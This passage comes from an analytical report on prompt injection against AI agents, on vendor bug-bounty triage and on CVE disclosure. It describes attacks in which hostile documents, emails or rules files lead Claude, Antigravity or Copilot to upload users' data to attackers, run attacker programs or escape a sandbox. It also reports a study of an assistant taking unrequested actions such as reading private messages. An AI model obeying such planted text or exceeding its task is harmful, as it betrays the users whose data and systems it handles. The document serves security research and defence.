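Most of these studies involved people who write software. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what its tasks required. One group had to approve or reject each action, and they approved 40% of the unnecessary ones.

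Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many travellers would welcome. Excluding the call, the approval rate drops to about 32%. The remaining approvals include those of 12 people who let the assistant read private messages and 12 who let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

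Yan gave another group the kind of control that vendors often recommend. Before the day began, these participants set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. This group blocked fewer unnecessary actions than the group without rules. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control.

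The assistant in that experiment was overeager, but nobody had attacked it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to the Cowork case. In that study, 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a note hidden in a CV influenced the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks.

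Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because mentioning risks makes a vendor seem open. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and gave people something quick to check. A help page does not interrupt the task, and a request to look for suspicious actions gives users something broad and vague to check.

Experiencing an attack may teach people more than reading about one. After the experiment, over 90% of the participants who perceived the risk said they would be more cautious. But they were only reporting their intentions, and the same researchers found that awareness of a risk often failed to change behaviour.

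Supervision can still help when the system asks for confirmation at a useful point. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants worked on long tasks with an agent. Asking them to confirm partway through, rather than only at the end, reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% preferred it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* found that people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page while following the agent's actions.

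### How losses at each step add up

Suppose that 30% of users see a warning, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it can act on it. The figures are invented. The share of users the warning protects is

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

Clearer wording could raise the share of users protected to at most 15%, even if everyone who saw the warning understood it, because 70% of users would still not see it and half of the rest could not follow it. If the vendor instead showed the original warning to everyone, 25% would be protected. A protective default covers everyone at first, and if 40% of users turn it off, 60% still have it.

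The calculation treats acting on a warning as a one-time step, which is roughly true of choosing a folder but not of monitoring an agent. If the 7.5% have to stay alert through 100 tasks, with an independent 99% chance of doing so each time, their chance of staying alert throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Only about 2.7% of all users would then be protected throughout. A vendor that has to rely on a warning should therefore prefer advice that people can follow once, such as creating a separate folder.

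### Administrators and expert users

Warnings are more likely to work when reading them is part of someone's job. A company's administrator can use a vendor's help page to decide whether to turn off web search or Claude in Chrome, or to limit which folders the agent can reach. Suppose that 60% of administrators see a warning, 90% of those understand it and 90% of those can act on it. Then about 49% of all administrators can act on the warning, and each one who does protects a whole office. Administrators may also need a detailed page that would overwhelm a home user.

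Expertise also helps people supervise agents, but not reliably. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but only seven advanced programmers and six beginners took part. Frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to save their attention for moments when something looks wrong, which would not help them catch an attack that looks normal.

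Li and colleagues found that technical experts were sometimes more susceptible than other people, because they trusted the content the agent produced and focused on whether its process was sound. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that only 30.8% of the software practitioners surveyed reviewed an agent's changes step by step. One interviewee said that following the agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

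Experts therefore have a clearer advantage in setting up an agent than in watching it for hours. An organisation can use that advantage by having specialists turn the vendor's warning into local rules. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, published by the college's IT service in August 2026, condensed Anthropic's advice into seven practices. It also told staff to consider how sensitive their data was and, where appropriate, to consult their managers and whoever was responsible for the data. An employee unsure about a folder of student records would have someone to ask, which Anthropic's page alone does not provide. But Dartmouth also told staff to watch what Claude was doing and reminded them that they were responsible for anything it did on their behalf.

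## How vendors sort reports about risks they have documented

A vendor's security staff also use its published warnings to sort researchers' reports, and can close a report if the attack matches a risk the company has already described. Suppose someone had reported the weakness in the accountant's assistant a month before the theft, and the vendor's help page already warned about hostile documents. The vendor could truthfully reply that it already knew about the risk. The researcher would earn nothing, the engineers might never see the report, and the assistant could still open the private file and contact the stranger's address.

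### How a warning becomes a triage rule

Vendors reject such reports under several labels, which should mean different things. If a problem is "known" or a "duplicate", the vendor has already recorded it and may be working on a fix. If the behaviour is "intended", the vendor is probably not working on a fix, because the product is working as designed. "Out of scope" means only that the programme does not cover this kind of problem, however serious it is. A "model safety" report goes to the people who deal with what the model writes rather than with what the software lets it do. A researcher who receives any of these labels knows that the vendor will not pay for the report, but often does not know whether it will fix the problem.

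Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. Of these, 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 48 mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection and four excluded them. Three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight excluded them. Nine accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, and none excluded them.

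Data theft by prompt injection fits more than one of these categories. A researcher can describe it as a model following text it should have ignored or as a stranger reading a customer's files, and vendors seem much more likely to consider a report that uses the second description.

When companies explained an exclusion, they most often said that the problem had no demonstrable impact or that the model was behaving as expected. Others said they could not reliably reproduce such problems or, less often, could not patch them. GitHub wrote that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability tradeoff".

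Piao and colleagues do not list earlier documentation among the main reasons, but Google and Microsoft apply it through general rules about known problems. These rules suit ordinary bugs well, because a known bug is usually one fault that one repair removes. Prompt injection can lead to many different attacks, and a vendor could stop some of them by closing a connection or adding an approval step. Once a vendor has listed prompt injection as known, its staff can close a report about any of these attacks without asking whether they could stop that one.

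### What four companies ask for

In a severity classification from November 2024, Microsoft rated prompt injections by their results. An injection was critical if it let an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim had to click something, the rating dropped one step to "important". Microsoft treated an injection that only changed the model's answer as a content issue, to be assessed separately. The hidden text that gets a job candidate approved would probably count as a content issue.

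In its bounty rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also lists three kinds of report that typically earn no payment: injections that affect only the attacker, flaws that are already public and known, and types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Outsiders may be unable to tell which types those are or how long the investigation will last.

Google's 2023 criteria covered prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or property. In October 2025 it opened a separate reward programme for AI products. According to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, this also covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door,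 and one that sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. SecurityWeek reported top base rewards of $20,000 for changing a victim's data in a flagship product and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features" and call for protections around the feature. This is close to the difference between a bug and a design choice, and prompt injection in an agent could arguably be either.

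OpenAI sets the most precise condition for accepting a report. In March 2026, it opened a bounty for safety problems that might not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty covers prompt injections in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time.

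The threshold makes reports easier to check. If staff try an attack five times, one that works half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, while one that works a tenth of the time has only about a 41% chance. But an attack doesn't need to be that reliable to do harm. If an attacker sends 1,000 people a message that fools one agent in ten, and all their agents read it, the attacker would still rob about 100 of them. As models get harder to fool, more of the remaining attacks will probably fall below the threshold.

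Anthropic does not mention prompt injection in its bounty rules of 7 May 2026. It asks for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes problems with what the model writes, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. A theft by prompt injection usually involves both the model and the code around it, so whether Anthropic accepts a report depends largely on which part its staff think has failed. Reports about model safety go elsewhere, and researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement before joining Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

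These rules also cover a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. Other software on the computer may then run an edited file. Anthropic says the user who turned the mode on is responsible for this, and does not count it as a vulnerability.

| Company | What a prompt injection must do to count | Reports it typically turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not stated; the researcher must show a flaw in infrastructure or code | Jailbreaks and other content problems; duplicates; file edits in a mode the user turned on |
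| Google | Change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without approval | Jailbreaks in the researcher's own session; problems Google already knows about |
| Microsoft | Expose another user's data or use that user's privileges | Injections that affect only the attacker; known public flaws; types of flaw awaiting a broad fix |
| OpenAI | Make a victim's agent cause harm or leak data, at least half the time | Jailbreaks; content problems with no demonstrable safety impact |

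All four companies exclude most jailbreaks, which is reasonable because a jailbreak usually affects only the person who carries it out. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI say roughly how much harm a prompt injection must do for a report of it to qualify. A report of the theft of the accountant's file seems valid under all three sets of rules, unless the company receiving it decides that it already knew about the problem.

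### The Claude Files API case

In autumn 2025, Anthropic let Claude contact the internet while running code for a user. Johann Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how a hostile document could exploit this to steal the user's data. When the user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude copied an earlier conversation into a file and uploaded it through Anthropic's Files API, a file storage service. Claude used the attacker's key for the upload, so the file went to the attacker's account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes.

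Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform many companies use to receive reports. The vendor closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope as outlined in the Policy Page", saying it considered the problem a model safety issue.

The policy could be read to include or exclude the report. The version in force at the time (Anthropic, 2026) excluded "adversarial testing of our models" and content issues with prompts and responses, but it covered misconfigurations. A list of permitted addresses that lets data reach a stranger's account can reasonably count as a misconfiguration. Rehberger argued that safety protects people from accidents and security protects them from adversaries. He also proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This fix is a stronger argument for treating the flaw as a security issue,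 because it would require no change to the model.

On 30 October Rehberger reported in an update that Anthropic had confirmed that data-theft flaws like this one were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* places this confirmation after Rehberger had published his findings. This order suggests that publication helped prompt the correction, but Anthropic might have caught the mistake anyway.

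The name Anthropic gave the default setting, "Package managers only", was part of the problem. Package managers are services from which programmers download ready-made code, so a user would probably take the name to mean that Claude could download software and do little else. But the first address on the permitted list was Anthropic's own, which is not a package manager and accepts uploads. Rehberger thought other addresses on the list might allow similar attacks.

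Anthropic published the list and warned in the same documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties. It advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. But to recognize the risk from the list, a user would also have needed to know that one customer's Claude could upload files to another customer's account. Anthropic described the default as balancing "functionality with security", which gave users little reason to check.

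About eleven weeks after Anthropic put the report in scope, PromptArmor was still able to use the same weakness against Cowork. Anthropic kept both exclusions in its February 2026 policy, so another member of staff could have made the same mistake. The May 2026 policy no longer excludes adversarial testing of models, and it defines content problems more narrowly.

### Google Antigravity and its known-issues page

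When Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, its terms of use stated that the editor "is known to have certain security limitations", including data exfiltration and unauthorised code execution, according to Dataconomy's *Antigravity runs out of credits so fast developers are quitting immediately* (2025). By 25 November, Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red had described five weaknesses that Antigravity shared with Windsurf, including two ways to leak a developer's passwords and the lack of an approval step for MCP tools. Rehberger considered most of them relatively simple to fix.

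The best-documented dispute concerns a flaw that Mindgard reported in the Antigravity editor. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), its researchers found the flaw within a day of the editor's release. An attacker prepares a software project that includes a file of rules for the editor's agent. When a developer opens the project and sends the agent any message, even "hi", the agent follows the attacker's rules and replaces Antigravity's MCP configuration file. Antigravity then starts the attacker's program every time it opens, even without a project. Uninstalling and reinstalling the editor does not remove the altered file.

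Mindgard reported this to Google on 19 November. Two days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but in its message it wrote "we already know about this issue" and linked to its page of known issues. These answers are hard to reconcile, because Google was telling the public that it was working to fix the issues on that page.

Mindgard objected the same day, saying the flaw it had reported matched neither of the two listed issues, and Google reopened the report. One issue was data exfiltration, which is a different harm from installing a program. The other was code execution, but Google had limited that issue to users who let the agent run some or all commands automatically. Google asked researchers to report attacks that worked with automatic commands turned off, as Mindgard's did.

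That seems decisive, since Google had specifically invited such reports. Mindgard also argued, less convincingly, that the flaw was not prompt injection, because the agent was obeying a rules file that Antigravity is designed to trust. But an attacker wrote the file and the model followed it as an instruction, which is what most people mean by prompt injection. Google could also have pointed out that the developer had marked the project as trusted, although the agent would not work otherwise.

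On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the page's entry on data exfiltration without telling Mindgard. The entry had covered leaks through formatted text, and it now also covered "multiple vectors", tool use and "other means". Mindgard says the new wording still did not cover its flaw, which makes it less likely that Google rewrote the page to exclude its report. The change mattered more for other people's findings, such as Rehberger's leak through a tool that reads web pages.

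Mindgard published its account that day. Later that day, Google asked about one of its settings, then said it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. Google initially judged the flaw not severe enough for a reward, but a panel would look again. In Mindgard's account, last updated on 8 December, both decisions are still open.

The page may also have led PromptArmor not to privately report an attack that the page did not cover. As Willison described it, the attack sent stolen data out through Antigravity's browser agent. In the text that Mindgard copied from the page, Google excluded the browser agent from both known issues. Willison thought the page included it, so even an experienced reader could misjudge what Google already knew.

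Some researchers have used Google's known-issues page against the company. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) cites the page's invitation to file a report as evidence that the agent should not be able to run code without asking when Secure Mode is on. Researchers can therefore read a list of known issues as a promise that the vendor will prevent whatever falls just outside it.

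### When a protective mode failed

Pillar Security fared much better than Mindgard when it reported a way around Antigravity's Secure Mode, since Google patched the flaw and paid for the report. Google described Secure Mode as its strictest setting, which runs commands in a sandbox, limits network access and stops the agent from writing outside the project folder. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026) explains that Antigravity treated the agent's file-search tool as part of itself and ran it before Secure Mode had checked anything. Pillar's researcher Dan Lisichkin said that the boundary "simply never sees this call". Pillar found that an attacker could use the tool to run programs.

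Both reports described attacks that began with text from an attacker and ended with the attacker's program running on a developer's computer. Google could have filed both under "code execution through prompt injection". However, Pillar could show that a mode Google promoted to cautious users had failed. Mindgard's attack also worked under the strictest settings its researchers could find, but they had to base their argument on a sentence in a list of exceptions.

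### Whether a promise leads to a fix

The contrast suggests that vendors fix a flaw when it breaks a boundary they have promised to enforce, but not when they have disclaimed the risk. A fair test of this must judge the promise by what the vendor had published before the report arrived, because otherwise any fix could count as proof of a promise.

| Report | Vendor's position beforehand | What the vendor did |
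|---|---|---|
| Secure Mode in Antigravity | Promised a sandbox and restrictions | Patched it and paid |
| Mindgard's report on Antigravity | Disclaimed code execution, except with automatic commands off | Closed the report, reopened it, then filed a bug |
| Files API in Claude | Warned of data theft, but limited connections by default | Closed the report, then put it in scope; fixed in Cowork by May 2026 |
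| Claude Desktop Extensions | Left permissions to the user | Declined to fix it |
| SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Rated theft of another user's data as serious | Patched it |

Claude Code's trust prompt is the clearest support for this explanation. Anthropic fixed attacks that worked before the developer clicked yes but not those that worked afterwards. The product and the attacker's method were much the same in both cases, and the main difference was whether the attack crossed the security boundary Anthropic had set. Claude Desktop Extensions also fits the explanation.

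The Files API case fits less well. Claude contacted an address on the published list, so the attack broke no explicit rule, and Anthropic had warned about this kind of theft. Anthropic still decided that the report was in scope. Vendors also fix particular vulnerabilities even when they have warned about the general risk. Willison lists many data-theft attacks that rely on a weakness the whole industry admits to, and vendors promptly fixed almost all of them.

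Microsoft has done the same with Copilot. It fixed a flaw that let attackers hijack a user's session through a link, according to Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026). OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a second patched flaw, which exposed emails and authentication codes and received a CVE number.

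Another explanation is that vendors fix whatever has a clear, limited repair. OpenAI comes close to making this a rule, since it considers problems outside its listed categories if they cause direct harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Pillar's flaw fits both explanations because it involved a broken promise and had a fairly obvious repair. The Files API case supports the repair explanation, because Anthropic could tie uploads to the user's account, but the Claude Desktop Extensions case supports the broken-promise explanation, because Anthropic chose not to add a confirmation step when it could have.

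Neither explanation accounts for Google's first reply to Mindgard. Google had asked for reports of attacks in the configuration Mindgard used, but closed the report anyway. A hurried mistake seems the most likely cause, as with Anthropic's one-hour closure. On this evidence, a published promise helps a researcher win an appeal but doesn't ensure that staff notice the promise when they first review the report. The evidence is thin, because the table includes only cases that researchers chose to publicise, and several of those researchers sell security products. Reports that a vendor wrongly closed and nobody wrote about would be missing.

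### Why vendors turn reports down

Vendors have good reasons for strict triage. A new product attracts many researchers, and they tend to find the same things. A week after Antigravity's release, at least five sets of findings were public, and two of the researchers behind them had independently reported the leak through images. If Google paid for every demonstration of the same weakness, people could earn money by rewording someone else's attack. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce, and pays once when several flaws have the same underlying cause.

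Vendors also have to read every report they receive. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers in a year, up from 344 the year before. Those figures exclude researchers whose reports earned nothing. An engineer can need hours to disprove a plausible report that an AI tool produced in minutes. Anthropic warns that it may close unproven reports from automated scanners or AI systems, and requires a working demonstration.

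Companies also want their bounties to lead to fixes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, OpenAI explained that "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements". OpenAI learns nothing new from a report that merely shows a model following hostile text, and its engineers get nothing specific to change.

Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 rules that it was working on a more complete fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, and that it would probably close reports as duplicates if that work would fix them. The broader fix could well protect users better than patching each bypass separately. But Anthropic gave no date for it, and until it is finished, attackers can use the bypasses described in the closed reports.

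These reasons mostly justify refusing to pay for a report, and whether to fix the flaw is a separate decision. Google eventually separated the two in Mindgard's case, when it sent the flaw to the product team while doubting that it deserved a reward. It could have replied on the first day that the report earned no money but that engineers would check whether this route was open under the strict settings. That would have taken some staff time, though probably less than closing the report, reopening it and asking for more details after publication.

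How a programme treats new products also matters. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) put all its online services in scope by default, including new ones from the day of release. Anthropic treats products in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means smaller rewards. One argument for this is that a new product changes quickly and its makers may already know about many of its faults. But outsiders also find serious problems in the first month. Mindgard needed one day to find its flaw in Antigravity, and PromptArmor published its attack on Cowork two days after launch.

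Anthropic may award $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, even if it doesn't fix the risk. This rewards people for improving the warnings, which is better than nothing when Anthropic cannot remove the risk. But it also lets the company settle a report cheaply when it could remove the risk, and it may tell the next researcher who finds the same weakness that the report is a duplicate.

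## What publication, deadlines and CVE records change

If a vendor closes a researcher's report, the researcher can still publish it. Publication warns customers and embarrasses the vendor, but it also informs attackers. Economists measured both effects in ordinary software in the early 2000s.

### Whether publication speeds up fixes

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied how long vendors took to release patches, using records from the SecurityFocus database and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors. They found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch for an unpatched flaw on any given day once the flaw was public.

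Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the 2001 to 2003 data that the four had released. In the raw figures, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blog attributed this to severity, because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model.

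However, the blog's interpretation of its first model seems to be backwards. It used a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient normally means that the event, here a patch, comes sooner. The main coefficient for private disclosure is positive. Under the normal interpretation, vendors patched a private flaw of average severity faster than a public one in 2001 and 2002, and slower in 2003. The blog also describes the model's fit as "very poor", so its percentages are not much use as a check on the original result.

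### Whether publication attracts attackers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, so they could treat any traffic matching a known attack as a real attack. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on each during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared flaws that had become public with flaws that were still secret, and found that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48.

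Those figures are uncertain. The first estimate is an average of eight comparisons between successive periods. The first three account for all of the increase, and the other five average slightly below zero. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. A second method gave an effect of 0.11 attacks a day, and a third, which allowed for the time since publication and patching, gave far larger changes. Publication increased attacks under all three methods, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

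On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch, and 16 days after publication when a patch came out with the announcement. Arora and colleagues think patches gave attackers information they could use to build their tools faster.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws disclosed to a limited audience. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. According to *MIS 9003*, Temple University course notes that summarise the study, the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers started earlier and lost interest sooner.

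### What carries over to AI services

Part of the 2006 paper's model of attackers helps to show what is different about AI services. Suppose an attacker makes *k* attacks at random, a share *n* of users has the flawed product, and a share *θ* of those users has patched it. The expected number of successful attacks is

*k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*).

If there are 1,000 attacks and half of all users run the product, 500 attacks succeed before anyone patches. Once 60% of the product's users have patched, 200 still succeed. In ordinary software the patched share, *θ*, rises slowly because each customer has to install the patch. In the meantime, attackers can use what the patch reveals.

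When the vendor runs the product on its own servers, *θ* can go from zero to one on the day it deploys a fix. Publishing the details afterwards gives attackers little they can use against that product, although a rival's product may have the same flaw. The argument for keeping quiet after a patch is therefore much weaker for a hosted assistant. It still applies to agents that people install, such as Claude Code and Antigravity, because a company may keep using an old version for months.

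*θ* stays at zero before the vendor releases a fix, or if it plans none. Publication then makes attacks easier to prepare while customers have nothing to install, though they can disconnect a tool or stop using the product. It probably saves attackers less work than it did for the flaws in the honeypot study, because a prompt injection is often ordinary prose that an attacker can write without much technical skill.

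The finding that publication speeds up patches is harder to apply to risks that vendors document, because it concerns flaws that vendors could patch. A vendor that calls a behaviour intended may not be preparing a patch. LayerX's report on Claude Desktop Extensions got plenty of press coverage, and Anthropic still declined to change the product. But in the Files API case, Anthropic reversed its decision within days of publication.

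### What a CVE record does for defenders

A CVE record names the affected product and usually lists the versions that contain the fix, so a company's scanner can flag old copies. The security team can then rank the updates by severity and later confirm that someone installed them. The volume of records makes this automation necessary. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Few security teams would find a flaw that a vendor mentions only in its release notes.

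Aonan Guan found prompt-injection flaws that could be used to steal passwords and access keys through three agents that work with GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so customers on older versions had no notice that they were at risk, and a scanner would not have flagged the flaws.

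Cloud providers generally kept flaws that they fixed on their own servers out of the CVE catalogue, because such fixes usually require no action from customers. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys reports of flaws, told SearchSecurity that the purpose of CVEs is to alert recipients that they may need to act.

In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. It also added a filter for customers who don't want to see these CVEs. Google Cloud later made a similar promise, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Both promises cover only critical flaws, so neither requires the vendor to disclose a hosted flaw it rates lower.

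A scanner can do little with a CVE record for a hosted service, because the customer has no installed version to compare. But customers can still use the record to learn when they were exposed. If the accountant's assistant had leaked files for a month before the vendor fixed it, the accountant would want to know which month, so she could check her own records and decide whether to tell her clients.

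### Who decides whether documented behaviour gets a CVE

CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which are vendors, issue CVE numbers. They follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. An authority may not refuse a number solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists.

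Documentation can affect whether a default setting counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, a default should count if it behaves in surprising or poorly documented ways, or if attackers can exploit it directly. But an authority may decide that a default is not a vulnerability if it is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". A vendor can meet the documentation requirement by publishing a help page, but the default must also be widely known. Few of the people in the studies of supervised agents would have known enough to satisfy that requirement.

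The rules give vendors more leeway on optional settings. If an authorised user makes a well-documented change to a non-default setting, the result should normally not count as a vulnerability. A way past an "inherently imperfect" protection should normally not count either, unless the protection is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most rewordings that get past a prompt-injection filter are therefore probably excluded, but a wrongly chosen address on a list of permitted domains looks more like a specific flaw.

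A flaw can lose its CVE record because the vendor's documentation warns about the risk. In spring 2026, Francesco Cipollone of Phoenix Security confirmed three flaws in Claude Code that could let an attacker run commands. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a post very hostile to the company. All three flaws received CVE numbers, and sec-certs' *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) lists the first as high severity. The numbering authority later rejected the third, CVE-2026-35022. According to the reason reproduced by Vulners, the behaviour was intended because Claude Code's built-in help text warns people to use its non-interactive mode only in trusted directories.

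Removing the record has some logic, because somebody has to choose non-interactive mode and the warning is fairly clear about when not to use it. But people often use such modes in automated jobs, where nobody is present to notice an untrusted project. Whoever wrote the job may have read the help text a year earlier or copied the command from a colleague. Without the record, scanners also lack the signal that would have led them to these jobs.

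Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CVE numbering authority for its own products on 28 July 2026. Under the CVE rules, the authority responsible for a product gets the first opportunity to assign a number. Anthropic, which writes the warnings for Claude, therefore also decides first whether the behaviour they describe is a vulnerability.

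The vendor's decision on whether to assign a CVE number is not final, and what happens next depends on whether the flaw is public. If it is already public and the vendor declines to assign a number, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must make its own decision. If the flaw is still private and the vendor says no vulnerability exists, the researcher has to open a dispute. In one dispute described in CVE Board minutes, one authority did not consider a report a vulnerability, but another eventually published the record. According to the minutes, existing guidance does not always cover such cases clearly. In other minutes, the Board discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get numbers.

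The rules also explain why OX Security's CVEs all belong to products built on MCP. If developers can use a protocol securely, each insecure product gets its own CVE. The shared design gets one only if there is no secure way to use the protocol.

### EchoLeak and the Claude web-fetch leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions by searching a user's email and files. The security firm Aim Security reported it in January 2025. An attacker sent the victim an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. It then produced an image link containing some of that material. The victim's software automatically loaded the image through a trusted Microsoft service,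 and the data reached the attacker. The victim did not have to open the email or click anything.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its servers and published the CVE in June 2025. It said that customers did not need to act and that it knew of no attacks. Microsoft closed this route even though the model was still not immune to hostile emails.

Anthropic also closed the web-fetch route that Ayush Paul had used to get a user's name, home city and employer out of Claude. Willison reported on 15 July 2026 that the company paid Paul no bounty because it said it had already found the problem internally. His account mentions no CVE. Outsiders can't easily check when Anthropic's staff found the flaw, or how long they would have taken to close it if Paul had not reported it.

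The Copilot flaw was more serious than the Claude one. It exposed company email and files, whereas Paul demonstrated the theft of three personal details, and his attack worked only if Claude visited a page that the attacker controlled. But the attack drew on Claude's memory of earlier conversations, and some users tell Claude far more sensitive things than where they work. Under the CVE rules, a flaw should get a number if it could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to assess the risk. There is a good case for giving a number to the web-fetch leak, even though no customer could have installed a fix.

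### Eight cases compared

In the table, "none reported" means that the published accounts mention no CVE.

| Case | Reported | Vendor's classification | Published | CVE | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Critical vulnerability | June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | Fixed on the servers |
| Files API, Claude | 25 October 2025 | Out of scope, then in scope | By 30 October 2025 | None reported | Fixed in Cowork by May 2026 |
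| Mindgard's flaw, Antigravity | 19 November 2025 | Intended and already known, then reopened | 25 November 2025 | None reported | Bug filed; no decision by 8 December 2025 |
| Secure Mode, Antigravity | 6 January 2026 | Valid, with a bounty | After the patch | None reported | Patched 28 February 2026 |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Before 9 February 2026 | Outside the threat model | 9 February 2026 | None reported | Not fixed |
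| Non-interactive mode, Claude Code | Spring 2026 | Informative | Spring 2026 | CVE-2026-35022, later rejected | Treated as intended |
| Three agents for GitHub | Not stated | Valid, with bounties | Over several months | None | No public advisories |
| Web fetch, Claude | Not stated | Already found internally | By 15 July 2026 | None reported | Fixed, no bounty |

The only flaw in the table that still has a CVE was fixed, but so were at least three without one. The CVE may not have caused even the EchoLeak fix in the first row, because Microsoft had probably decided to make that fix before it published the number. A CVE more clearly affects what customers can find out afterwards.

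Nobody can work out from these eight cases how often vendors fix what people report, because they are again only the publicised ones. Researchers have more reason to publicise a quarrel than a prompt repair, which makes vendors look worse than they are. But some researchers give up after a rejection or sign agreements that keep them silent, so some cases that would reflect badly on vendors never become public.

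### Whether to report each successful injection

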